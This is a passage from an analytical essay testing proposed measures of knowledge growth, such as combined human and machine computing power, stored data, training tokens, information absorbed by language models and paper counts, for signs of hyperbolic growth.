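If each person counts as 10¹⁵, 8.2 billion people total 8.2 × 10²⁴, about 205 times the machine total. If the machine total triples every year and population barely changes, it equals the human total after ln(205)/ln(3) = 4.8 years, in early 2031. The next table repeats the calculation for other weights, including 10¹², the smartphone's speed.

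| Operations per second per person | All people | People ÷ machines, March 2026 | Machines draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 8.2 × 10²¹ | 0.2 | late 2024 |
| 10¹³ | 8.2 × 10²² | 2 | late 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 205 | early 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 8.2 × 10²⁶ | 20,500 | spring 2035 |
| 10²¹ | 8.2 × 10³⁰ | 205 million | late 2043 |

Each factor of ten in the weight moves the date by ln(10)/ln(3), or about two years. Carlsmith's main range alone spans more than eight years, from a date already reached to the middle of the next decade. The growth rate matters less. With the central weight, machines would match human minds in total computing power in early 2032 if the machine total grew 2.5-fold a year, and in late 2030 if it grew 3.3-fold.

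Leaving out other computers makes little difference. Five billion smartphones at 10¹² operations per second would add only an eighth to the machine total.

It is tempting to read the crossover as the moment when machines start to do most of the world's thinking. The calculation doesn't support this. It compares peak speeds, and many of the chips are busy ranking advertisements or waiting for work. (Most people aren't doing research either.)

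### Why the total always seems to accelerate

Adding people to machines also creates a trap for anyone looking for hyperbolic growth. Suppose people's computing power is H·exp(ht) and machines' is M·exp(mt), with constant growth rates h and m. Neither affects the other. Let s be the machines' share of the total. The growth rate g of the total is the average of the two rates, weighted by share:

g = (1 − s)h + sm

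The share changes at the rate ds/dt = (m − h)s(1 − s), so

dg/dt = (m − h) × ds/dt = (m − h)²s(1 − s)

A square is never negative, and s lies between 0 and 1, so dg/dt is positive whenever the two rates differ. The total's growth rate therefore always rises, as the faster-growing part becomes a larger share of the total. On a logarithmic scale the curve bends upwards, as a hyperbola does, even though both parts are exponentials. The growth rate can never exceed m, so the total never reaches infinity.

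The effect is large enough to mislead. The table below uses the central weight of 10¹⁵ and assumes that population grows 1 per cent a year while machine computing power triples each year. A hyperbola's doubling time is half the time left before it becomes infinite, so the last column adds twice the doubling time to the current date to show when someone who assumed hyperbolic growth would expect that to happen.

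| March of | Machines' share | Doubling time of the total (years) | Apparent date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5% | 45 | 2116 |
| 2028 | 4% | 12.6 | 2053 |
| 2030 | 28% | 2.2 | 2034 |
| 2031 | 53% | 1.2 | 2033 |
| 2032 | 77% | 0.8 | 2033 |
| 2034 | 97% | 0.7 | 2035 |

Three successive measurements from 2030 to 2032 would all put the singularity in 2033 or 2034, so the forecast would look stable. By then the doubling time would have fallen from decades to months. It would then settle at 7.6 months, and the forecast date would start moving later. This example includes no feedback effects.

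Changing the weight given to each person shifts the whole pattern in time. The false date appears about four years later with a weight of 10¹⁷ and about four years earlier with 10¹³, so choosing the weight that gives the best fit would amount to choosing the date. Three more of the five candidates have the same problem, because they add scientists to computing power, human time to computer time, and papers to code.

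Adding people's computing power to machines' assumes that one can replace the other at a fixed rate, so that enough chips could make up for having no scientists at all. If research needs both, multiplying them may be a better description, for example by taking the square root of their product. The result grows at the average of h and m, which is a constant rate of about 74 per cent a year with the figures above. The acceleration disappears, so the apparent singularity in the table came from adding the two quantities. The weight per person also stops affecting the trend, since it multiplies every value by the same factor.

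A real feedback loop would appear in the machine series alone. If AI were speeding up the growth of computing power the way science once sped up population growth, the doubling time of machine computing power would be shrinking. In Epoch AI's chip sales series, the doubling time lengthened after 2023.

### Research time

Another candidate in Valentin2026 is the time that people and computers spend on science. This measure is narrower because it excludes farmers and the chips that rank advertisements, so it is closer to the science-producing power in the equations.

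The human part is fairly easy to count. UNESCO estimated that the world had about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers in 2018, 14 per cent more than in 2014. At that rate, about 3.3 per cent a year, the number doubles every 21 years. It grew several times faster than the world's population, so total population was a poor guide to the trend in research effort even before modern AI.

Machines add to this time partly by saving researchers' hours. Suppose AI lets a scientist do a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours. If the scientist works the other seven hours at the same pace, output rises by 21 per cent. For all 8.9 million researchers, that would be like adding 1.9 million more, or about six years of growth at the earlier rate. The real effect would probably be smaller, because research has bottlenecks, such as running experiments, that saving time on reading and writing does not remove.

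A survey of scientists could measure the hours saved at one moment, but measuring a trend requires asking the same question repeatedly. Hours saved are also limited, because nobody can save more hours than they work.

Counting the hours that machines work avoids the ceiling, but the machine-hour is not a stable unit. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second takes about five and a half hours to write a million. On a chip that ran it twice as fast, the agent would do the same work in half the time, so the count of hours would fall by half.

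Converting machine work into the time a person would have taken is more promising. If a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take a person three hours, and the agents complete half of them unaided, they have done the equivalent of 15 hours of human work. This unit keeps its meaning when chips get faster or tokens get cheaper, and it can be added to researchers' own hours without guessing the brain's computing power.

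The share of tasks completed would make a poor trend line by itself, since it cannot pass 100 per cent and depends on the choice of tasks. Researchers are likely to hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hold the percentage down while the amount of work done kept rising. A usable series would also need the number and length of completed tasks, and would have to subtract the time people spend checking the results.

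## The volume of data stored, sent and used for training

The last candidate on Valentin2026's list is all available data, including books and the internet. It avoids the problem of adding brains to chips, since a book and a hard disk can both be measured in bytes. But anyone using this measure has to decide how many bytes to count for a television programme, whether an empty disk counts, and whether a second copy of a film counts as more data.

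### An inventory of 60 technologies

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) is the most thorough attempt to measure these capacities. It covers 60 technologies between 1986 and 2007, from books and vinyl records to hard disks and mobile phones. For each technology, Hilbert and López multiplied the number of devices by their average performance.

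| What the technology does | Growth per year, 1986–2007 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 1.5 |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 |
| Storage | 23% | 3.3 |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 12 |

*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) revised the rates slightly, to 61, 28, 25 and 7 per cent.

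The computing figure leaves out the kind of chips that matter most for AI today. Hilbert and López classed graphics processors, from which Nvidia's AI chips developed, as "application-specific" computers, along with the controllers in cars and microwave ovens. The computing power of this application-specific group grew 86 per cent a year, and general-purpose machines' share of all computing power fell from 41 per cent in 1986 to 3 per cent in 2007.

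The four rates also don't measure quite the same thing. The storage figure is the amount that all disks and tapes could hold, because nobody knows how full they are. The computing figure is the amount that all machines could compute if they ran all day, although Hilbert and López estimate that people used only 6 to 9 per cent of general-purpose capacity. The telecommunication and broadcasting figures include only what networks carried or audiences received.

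Capacity can far exceed use. If every internet subscription had run at its promised speed throughout 2007, the total would have been 13.6 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes, or a thousand exabytes). Counting only the 1.6 hours a day that people were online on average reduces the total to 0.9 zettabytes. The internet's main long-distance links carried about 0.068 zettabytes, a two-hundredth of the full-capacity total.

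Growth rates also differ. *A review of large-scale 'How much information?' inventories* (Hilbert, 2015) cites an estimate that the bytes Americans consumed grew only 5.4 per cent a year between 1980 and 2008. At that rate, consumption grows by a factor of 1.3 in five years, while storage capacity growing 25 per cent a year triples.

### Why compression matters

A disk's advertised capacity is the number of 0s and 1s it can hold. How much information fits into them depends on software. For example, most frames of a film closely resemble the frame before, so a good program can store only the differences.

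Hilbert and López therefore measure storage and communication in optimally compressed bits, the size the data would have if the best software of 2007 had compressed all of it without a noticeable loss of quality. By this measure, the video on a full one-megabyte disk would have come to a sixtieth of a megabyte in 1986, when it was stored without compression. It would have come to a third of a megabyte with the usual software of 1993, 0.45 with that of 2000, and a full megabyte with that of 2007. The same disk could therefore hold 60 times as much video in 2007 as in 1986.

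This method removes repetition within a file but not between files, so two copies of the same film count twice. Measuring how much of the world's data is unique would require compressing every file on Earth together, which Hilbert and López propose only as a thought experiment.

Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more…*, splits the growth into three factors:

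growth in capacity = growth in devices × growth in hardware per device × growth from compression

The table gives the average for each in per cent a year. The factors multiply, so the annual growth factor for storage is 1.046 × 1.080 × 1.110 = 1.25.

| | More devices | Better hardware | Better compression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 25.5 |
| Two-way telecommunication | 8.1 | 7.1 | 10.4 | 27.9 |
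| Broadcasting | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| General-purpose computing | 8 | 49 | not estimated | 61 |

Compression was the largest of the three for both storage and telecommunication, so a series based on hardware alone would have missed much of the growth. The split also helps forecasters see which parts of a trend can continue. The number of storage devices stopped growing around 2000, at 22 or 23 per person, but total capacity still grew 28 per cent a year until 2007. Compression contributed 38 per cent a year in that period, but only 8 per cent among digital devices alone, so most of the gain came from people replacing analogue media such as video tapes with compressed digital ones. By 2007, 94 per cent of storage capacity was digital, so little of this gain remained.

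### A curve that seemed to accelerate

Telecommunication is the one series in the inventory that might have pleased someone looking for hyperbolic growth. Its growth rate rose sharply in each seven-year period:

| Period | All two-way telecommunication | Digital only |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–93 | 7.7% a year | 28.6% a year |
| 1993–2000 | 24.9% | 31.4% |
| 2000–07 | 55.7% | 56.2% |

Much of this rise in the growth rate comes from digital networks' growing share of the traffic. The same effect appears when people's computing power is added to machines'. Digital networks grew quickly from the start but carried only 20 per cent of the traffic in 1986. By 2000 they carried 98 per cent, so the total's growth rate came close to theirs. Between the first two periods the total's growth rate more than tripled, while the digital rate hardly changed. The later rise, from 31 to 56 per cent, was a real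 acceleration, which Hilbert attributes mainly to broadband.

A reader of Valentin2026's first post tested the curve by extrapolating it. If the doubling time halves every seven years, and traffic rose 40-fold between 2000 and 2007, then traffic must rise by a factor of 40² in the next seven years and 40⁴ in the seven after that. The reader put the total increase between 2007 and 2021 at roughly nine orders of magnitude and judged this implausible without looking up any later figures.

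The 40-fold rise seems to be a misreading of a chart, since Hilbert's figures give a 22-fold rise. Using his figure reduces the required increase to about eight orders of magnitude, which is still absurd because it would have meant about 30 gigabytes per second for every person alive in 2021.

Cisco's *Five things that are bigger than the internet* forecast 2.8 zettabytes of internet traffic for 2021. That is 41 times the 0.068 zettabytes of 2007, an increase of 1.6 orders of magnitude, or 30 per cent a year. The 2021 figure is a forecast by a company that sells network equipment, and the two totals may not cover the same traffic. But even if the true figure for 2021 was ten times higher, the increase would be less than three orders of magnitude. Growth therefore slowed after 2007, whereas the hyperbolic pattern required it to speed up.

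### Doubling every hundred days

In the late 1990s, people in the telecommunications industry often repeated the mistaken claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the mistake cost investors a great deal of money. Andrew Odlyzko's *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers, links the claim to the telephone company WorldCom and its internet subsidiary UUNet.

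The claim was roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when traffic on the main US networks rose from about 16 terabytes a month to 1,500, doubling about every 110 days. Before and after those two years, it doubled only once a year. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) put growth at about 100 per cent a year, much faster than on other networks but slower than people often claimed.

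By the end of 2000, monthly internet traffic was 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes, 13 to 23 times the level of four years earlier. Doubling every 100 days would have multiplied it by 25,000 over those four years. Anyone could have checked the claim of 100-day doubling against published figures. In March 2000 the head of the London Internet Exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another, said that its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so", but the exchange's own statistics showed that doubling took more than 200 days.

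Companies had meanwhile laid cable for the traffic they expected. According to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet*, the telecoms crash of 2000 came when investors realised that the capacity built and under construction greatly exceeded demand. The false trend came from two years of real but unusual growth, similar to the rush for AI chips in 2023.

### IDC's datasphere

The figures that newspapers quote for "all the world's data" usually come from the market research company IDC. Its "global datasphere" measures the annual flow of data that people and machines create, capture or copy. For 2020, IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate Than Installed Storage Capacity* gives a datasphere of 64.2 zettabytes, of which less than 2 per cent survived into 2021. All the world's storage devices could hold only 6.7 zettabytes. If a million people stream the same film,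 the datasphere grows each time, even if no viewer keeps a copy.

Similar numbers can therefore measure different things. For 2007, IDC estimated the datasphere at 281 exabytes, and Hilbert and López estimated storage capacity at 295 exabytes. As Hilbert points out, the IDC figure includes messages sent as well as data stored, and counts raw 0s and 1s. The Hilbert and López figure covers only storage, in optimally compressed bits. IDC's report from that period has one page of notes on its method, whereas Hilbert and López published more than 300 pages on theirs.

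*The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018), an IDC white paper sponsored by the disk maker Seagate, contains a widely copied chart of the datasphere from 2010 to 2025. The reader who tested the telecommunication curve thought this chart looked as if someone had just plotted an exponential function, and Valentin2026 agreed that it seemed more like a nice picture than real data.

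The chart shows forecasts and model estimates, not measurements. The paper came out in November 2018, so seven of the 16 bars are forecasts. The others come from a model in which IDC estimates how many devices of more than 70 kinds are in use, then calculates how much data each kind creates and copies. Such a model can produce a smooth curve because its assumptions change smoothly from year to year. That smoothness is no evidence about the shape of real growth, so the chart neither supports nor rules out hyperbolic growth.

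The chart's forecast, from 33 zettabytes in 2018 to 175 in 2025, implies growth of 27 per cent a year. Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* reported the rate as 61 per cent, which would have given about 925 zettabytes in 2025. Growth of 27 per cent a year gives 53 zettabytes for 2020, about a sixth less than IDC later reported. IDC attributed the unusually high growth that year to people working and entertaining themselves at home during the pandemic. It had also changed some of the model's assumptions, so the two figures don't show how much of the difference came from extra data.

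The 2025–2029 edition came out in May 2025, and IDC was still using it in April 2026. That month, *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm*, a presentation by IDC's chief executive (Larini, 2026), gave a rate of 6.9 petabytes per second for 2025 and forecast 17.1 for 2029. These rates equal about 218 and 540 zettabytes a year, which implies annual growth of 25 per cent. A tenth of the data is original. If that share rose from 10 to 15 per cent over the four years, original data would grow 39 per cent a year instead of 25, so a forecaster interested in new knowledge would need to know both the share and how it is changing.

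### Text for training

Developers of language models need text, which makes up very little of the world's data. Hilbert and López estimate that one minute of broadcast television holds as many optimally compressed bits as 7.75 million to 19 million words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which hold as many bits as one to three years of broadcasts on one television channel. Nobody would expect a model to learn as much about the world from those broadcasts as from the text, which is one reason to distinguish the size of data from the information a model learns from it.

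Training sets have grown faster than either storage or internet traffic. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. This is a 120-fold increase in just under five years, or 2.6-fold a year. If developers split the fivefold annual growth in training compute equally between model size and training text, each would grow 2.2-fold (√5) a year, not far from the observed rate.

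The supply of text grows much more slowly. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the web pages indexed by search engines contain about 500 trillion tokens. It assumed that 10 to 40 per cent of this text was good enough for training and that developers could train on it several times. These adjustments give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The paper projected that the largest training sets would reach the size of this stock between 2026 and 2032.

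A simple extrapolation from Qwen3 at 2.6 times a year gives these dates:

| Effective stock (tokens) | Training sets reach it |
|---|---|
| 100 trillion | spring 2026 |
| 300 trillion | mid-2027 |
| 1,000 trillion | autumn 2028 |

A tenfold error in the size of the stock moves the date when training sets would reach it by less than two and a half years, because demand grows quickly. The growth rate matters more if developers slow down. If training sets grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, they would not reach 300 trillion tokens until mid-2030.

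Most of this stock is text that people wrote for their own reasons, and AI companies can do little to make them write faster. To double the 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web, every person alive would have to publish about 46,000 words, the length of a short novel. Chip supply has no comparable limit yet. A company can buy twice as many chips, and manufacturers can build more factories, although power supplies and money will eventually limit that too. If the series for human text flattened, that would therefore mean developers had used up one input, but they could still increase training compute by building larger models.

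Developers can also use the same text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much repeated text is worth. Their results fit the formula

effective tokens = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − exp(−R/15.4)))

where U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, so hardly anything is lost. Sixteen passes are worth only 10.6, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16.4. Since the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for several passes, multiplying it by 16 would count some of the benefit twice.

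Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write for training, is harder to put a limit on. One method is to have a model reword good human text. The developers of Kimi K2 compared this with plain repetition by testing models on short factual questions. A model trained on ten passes over the original text answered 24 per cent correctly, while one trained on a single pass over ten reworded versions answered 29 per cent correctly. The rewording added no facts, but it evidently helped the model learn those already in the text.

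Training on synthetic text can also make models worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before, and found that rare kinds of content disappeared and quality fell. Later experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues largely avoided this by keeping the original human text in the training set alongside the synthetic text. Developers have more reason to trust synthetic text when they can check it, as with computer code or answers to mathematics problems.

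Synthetic text removes the ceiling on training tokens but makes the count much easier to inflate. Epoch AI calculated that the world's Blackwell racks could produce 20 billion tokens per second for short requests. At that rate, they would produce 300 trillion tokens, equal to the whole effective stock of human text, in a little over four hours. A series that includes synthetic text would mostly show how much computing power developers chose to use to generate it.

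## Information learned, as distinct from data held

Synthetic text is only one reason why the amount of data is a poor guide to how much a model could learn from it. Copies add bytes but no information. A disk full of random digits holds as much information as a disk can, by the standard definition, yet nobody could learn anything useful from it.

### Three definitions

Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, measures how uncertain an observer is before seeing an outcome. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

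H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

Information gain is the fall in entropy, or uncertainty, when an observer learns something. With four equally likely suspects, a detective's uncertainty is 2 bits. A clue that clears two of them leaves 1 bit, so the detective gains 1 bit on first hearing it and nothing on hearing it again.

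The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so it can be defined for a single object without using probabilities. A one-line program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, whereas the shortest program that prints a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record. The first million digits of pi look as random as the tosses, but a short program can print them.

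Calculating entropy requires knowing the probabilities, as we do for a coin. The probabilities behind films and web pages are unknown, so Hilbert and López's optimally compressed bits only approximate their entropy. Kolmogorov complexity is even harder to calculate, since no program can compute it for every object. Compression gives only an upper limit on it, because a shorter program might exist. Information gain is the most practical of the three for AI, because a language model's own predictions supply the probabilities.

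### The area under a loss curve

Before each token of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits per token. Developers usually use natural logarithms, which give it in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. When the loss on unseen text falls, the model predicts that text with less uncertainty, which is information gain in the literal sense.

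Loss on unseen text falls roughly as

loss = E + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens so far, E is the unpredictability that no amount of data removes, and B and β are fitted constants. Early in training, each token costs the model more bits than it would at the end. Adding up this excess over the whole run gives the area between the loss curve and its final value:

∫₀ᴰ (B/u^β) du − D × (B/D^β) = B·D^(1−β)·β/(1−β)

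E cancels out. The area is zero for random digits, because the loss never falls, and small for a simple repeating pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the area as a rough estimate of how much information a model has absorbed into its weights.

The best-known constants come from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens in 2022. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from a published chart and found that the constants fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop too early. The published values were B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849, and the corrected values are B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658.

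For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the area with the corrected constants is 2,085.43 × (1.56 × 10¹³)^0.6342 × 0.577 = 2.8 × 10¹¹ nats. This equals 404 billion bits, or about 51 gigabytes. The table gives the same calculation for two other models.

| Model | Training tokens | Information absorbed, published constants | Information absorbed, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
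| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion | 38 billion bits | 33 billion bits |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 642 billion bits | 404 billion bits |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 36 trillion | 1,170 billion bits | 687 billion bits |

The two fits nearly agree for GPT-3, whose training set was within the range of the experiments. For Qwen3, which used 72 times as many tokens as the largest experiment, they differ by 70 per cent.

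Since the area is proportional to D^(1−β), tripling the data multiplies the area by 3^(1−β), which is 2.2 with the published β and 2.0 with the corrected one. With the corrected β, the 120-fold growth in training data from GPT-3 to Qwen3 corresponds to 21-fold growth in information absorbed, or 1.8-fold a year.

Most of the text is unlearnable detail. The corrected value of E, the irreducible loss, is 2.6 bits per token. Over Llama's training set, this comes to 5.1 terabytes, about 100 times what the model learned.

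These figures depend on several simplifying assumptions. The constants describe the final losses of many separate training runs, but the calculation treats those losses as points on the curve of a single run. It also assumes that every token is new and that all three developers' text resembled DeepMind's, although constants can vary a great deal between datasets. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a B of about 30,000 or 50,000 for Wikipedia, depending on the experimental design, and a β of 0.874 for Cosmopedia, a collection of AI-written textbooks. With that β, tripling the data would add only 15 per cent to the information absorbed.

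The formula is wrong at the start of training, where it implies an infinite loss. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) leaves out the runs with the least data because they don't yet follow the power law. The error hardly matters for large models, because the first 10 billion tokens contribute only about 2.5 per cent of Llama's total.

A more serious problem is that the formula ignores the size of the model. DeepMind's full equation includes a term for size, but that term stays constant during a run and cancels out, as E does. By this formula, a tiny model and a huge one would absorb the same amount from the same text, which can't be right. Finzi and colleagues also found that the area is typically several times larger than a stricter estimate, which counts the bits needed to describe how one model is trained on text that another generates. The 51-gigabyte figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude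 estimate.

An error in B affects only the size of the estimates, but an error in β also changes their growth rate. Once the constants are fixed, the area depends only on D, so any trend in it comes from the token count. If training data grows exponentially, so does the information absorbed, at 1 − β times the rate. If training data followed the hyperbola k/(T − t), the information would also reach infinity at T.

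### Information for an observer with limited computing power

Shannon's definition assumes an observer who can do any amount of calculation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages contain information about the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decode them, but they are useless to anyone else.

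V-information is an alternative to Shannon information that restricts the observer to a chosen set of prediction methods, V. It measures how much access to the data reduces the lowest average loss that any method in V can achieve. Suppose an encrypted message shows, once decoded, whether the enemy will attack. The odds are even, so the uncertainty beforehand is 1 bit. If no method in V can break the code, the uncertainty stays at 1 bit and the message carries no V-information. Decoding the message raises its V-information to 1 bit, so computation has created usable information, which is impossible under Shannon's definition.

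The choice of V matters even without codes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that data can contain a lot of information about an outcome and still be nearly useless to an observer limited to linear formulas. Researchers can estimate V-information reliably from samples, which is hard to do for Shannon's version. But V-information measures how well the observer can predict one thing from another, not how much a model has learned in total, which a forecaster would like to know.

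Finzi and colleagues propose "epiplexity" for this. They consider every program that can predict the data within a fixed limit on computation, and choose the one that minimises

length of the program + average bits needed to encode the data with its help

Epiplexity is the length of that program, and the other term is the randomness that remains. For random digits, the best program treats every digit as equally likely, so it is very short and nearly all the bits are randomness. A repeating pattern has low values for both terms. Epiplexity is high only when the data contains a lot of structure to learn.

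One test of epiplexity used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change step by step according to their neighbours. Language models had to predict a row after 48 steps. Under one rule, the patterns were periodic and the models learned them almost immediately. Under another, the models made no progress. Under a third, they kept improving slowly, and only this rule produced high epiplexity. The three rules are about equally simple to write down, so their outputs would have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity.

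Epiplexity also accounts for the information in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training method fit in a short program, so Kolmogorov complexity implies that the trained network contains almost no information. Yet the network needs megabytes of weights and plays better than any human. For an observer who can't repeat the training, those weights contain new information. The same reasoning explains how a model can learn more from synthetic text that adds no facts.

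Nobody has yet measured epiplexity year by year, and it would be an awkward basis for a trend because it can fall as AI improves. In another experiment with the third rule, models with little computing power learned an increasingly elaborate set of shortcuts. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that worked through the intermediate steps suddenly did better, probably because it had found the simple rule itself, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon with natural data, where more computation should normally reveal more structure. Even then, epiplexity for a fixed dataset levels off at a limit, given by the same formula as the area under the loss curve.

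### What a parameter can hold

A model's size limits how much it can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small models on random tokens, which leave nothing to learn except the tokens themselves. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. To find how much a model had memorised, the researchers took the total bits in the data and subtracted the bits needed to encode the data with the trained model's help.

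The amount memorised rose with the number of training sequences, then stopped at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore hold about 5,100 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the size of a model's file is a poor guide to what it can hold. On real text, models memorised individual passages until their capacity was nearly full, then increasingly learned patterns shared across passages.

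Other experiments have given figures lower than 3.6. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from how many facts they can recall, cites an earlier result of about 2 bits for invented facts.

In the LessWrong discussion of Valentin2026's proposal, a reader suggested tracking how much information a single decision-making agent usefully integrates. This measure is appealing because it applies equally to DNA, people and AI models, so the series could be very long. The reader expected it to be extremely hard to define and suggested the number of parameters as a rough substitute, assuming that a model doesn't integrate much more data than it has parameters. Morris and colleagues' result supports that assumption by putting the ceiling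 at a few bits per parameter. The next table compares this ceiling with the estimates from the loss curve.

| Model | Parameters | Ceiling at 3.6 bits each | Absorbed, corrected constants | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 630 billion bits | 33 billion bits | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 1,460 billion bits | 404 billion bits | 28% |
| Qwen3 (largest version) | 235 billion | 846 billion bits | 687 billion bits | 81% |

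From GPT-3 to Qwen3, the ceiling rose by a third while the estimated amount absorbed rose 21-fold. Developers had mostly been filling their models up, so parameter count would have missed nearly all of the change. (With the published constants, Qwen3 would have absorbed more than it could hold, another sign that the loss-curve formula needs to take size into account.)

Parameter counts go back to the small neural networks of the 1950s, and the reader thought they looked compatible with faster-than-exponential growth. Only this measure, of those considered here, has a long enough record to test that. But the record is weakest in recent years, because the leading companies rarely disclose the size of their models and sometimes replace a large model with a smaller, better one. We can estimate information from the loss curve only for models with a known number of training tokens, and those estimates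 cover only a few years. Adding up the information in all the world's models wouldn't lengthen the series, and it would again count copies of the same information, since most of the models learn from the same web pages.

### Few bits from reinforcement learning

All these estimates concern pre-training, but much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information relative to the computation used. When the model attempts a task and learns only whether it succeeded, it gains at most 1 bit. If its chance of success is p, the limit is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, which is 1 bit when p is 50 per cent and 0.08 bits when p is 1 per cent.

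An attempt may take 10,000 tokens of reasoning, so the model gains at most 0.0001 bits per token. On long tasks that take a million tokens, it gains at most a millionth of a bit per token. Ord puts the limit for pre-training at 16 bits per token at the start and about 3 bits per token for most of the run.

The figure of 3 bits per token overstates the gap, because most of those bits are detail that no model could predict. By the loss-curve estimate, Llama 3.1 405B absorbed only 0.026 bits per token on average. Reinforcement learning with 10,000-token attempts would then yield at least 260 times less information per token, not 30,000 times less. Ord checks the 3-bit figure against GPT-4 by assuming about 30 bits of storage for each of its trillion parameters and dividing the total by 10 trillion training tokens. A capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter would give 0.36 bits per token instead. The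 gap is still very large, especially for long tasks.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the few bits a model learns from reinforcement learning are more useful than those from pre-training because they all concern success at the task. Most of what pre-training teaches is about incidental wording. Reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten training steps. Training a model to predict every token of its own successful attempts supplies far more bits than reinforcement learning but works less well.

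*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning brought a model with 8 billion parameters to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits). Training on worked examples needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score. 26 bytes can't hold much mathematics, so the training probably made the model use abilities it already had.

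The two pieces agree on more than their titles suggest. Ord accepts that some bits are worth much more than others and expects reinforcement learning to produce deep but narrow skills. The reply accepts that reinforcement learning could never teach a model language from scratch and that it works only when pre-training has already made success reasonably likely.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts the information from all 5.3 million attempts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at less than 5.3 million bits. Adding that to the 404 billion bits from a pre-training run like Llama's would raise the total by about 0.001 per cent. A measure of bits learned would therefore have barely risen when reasoning models arrived, even though post-training had greatly reduced the pre-training a model needed. To correct for this, forecasters would have to weight each bit by how much it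 improves performance, which requires a separate measure of performance.

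## Papers and code as counts of knowledge produced

One of Valentin2026's candidates is the count of published papers plus written code, which avoids having to decide how much each bit is worth. Both have grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI has now made them easier to produce, so the counts can rise much faster than the knowledge they are supposed to represent.

### Three and a half centuries of papers

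Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases of publications, the longest of which starts in 1665. They fitted curves to the cumulative number of publications up to 2018. A single exponential gave growth of 4.1 per cent a year, which means doubling every 17.3 years. Several exponentials joined end to end fitted far better:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
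|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

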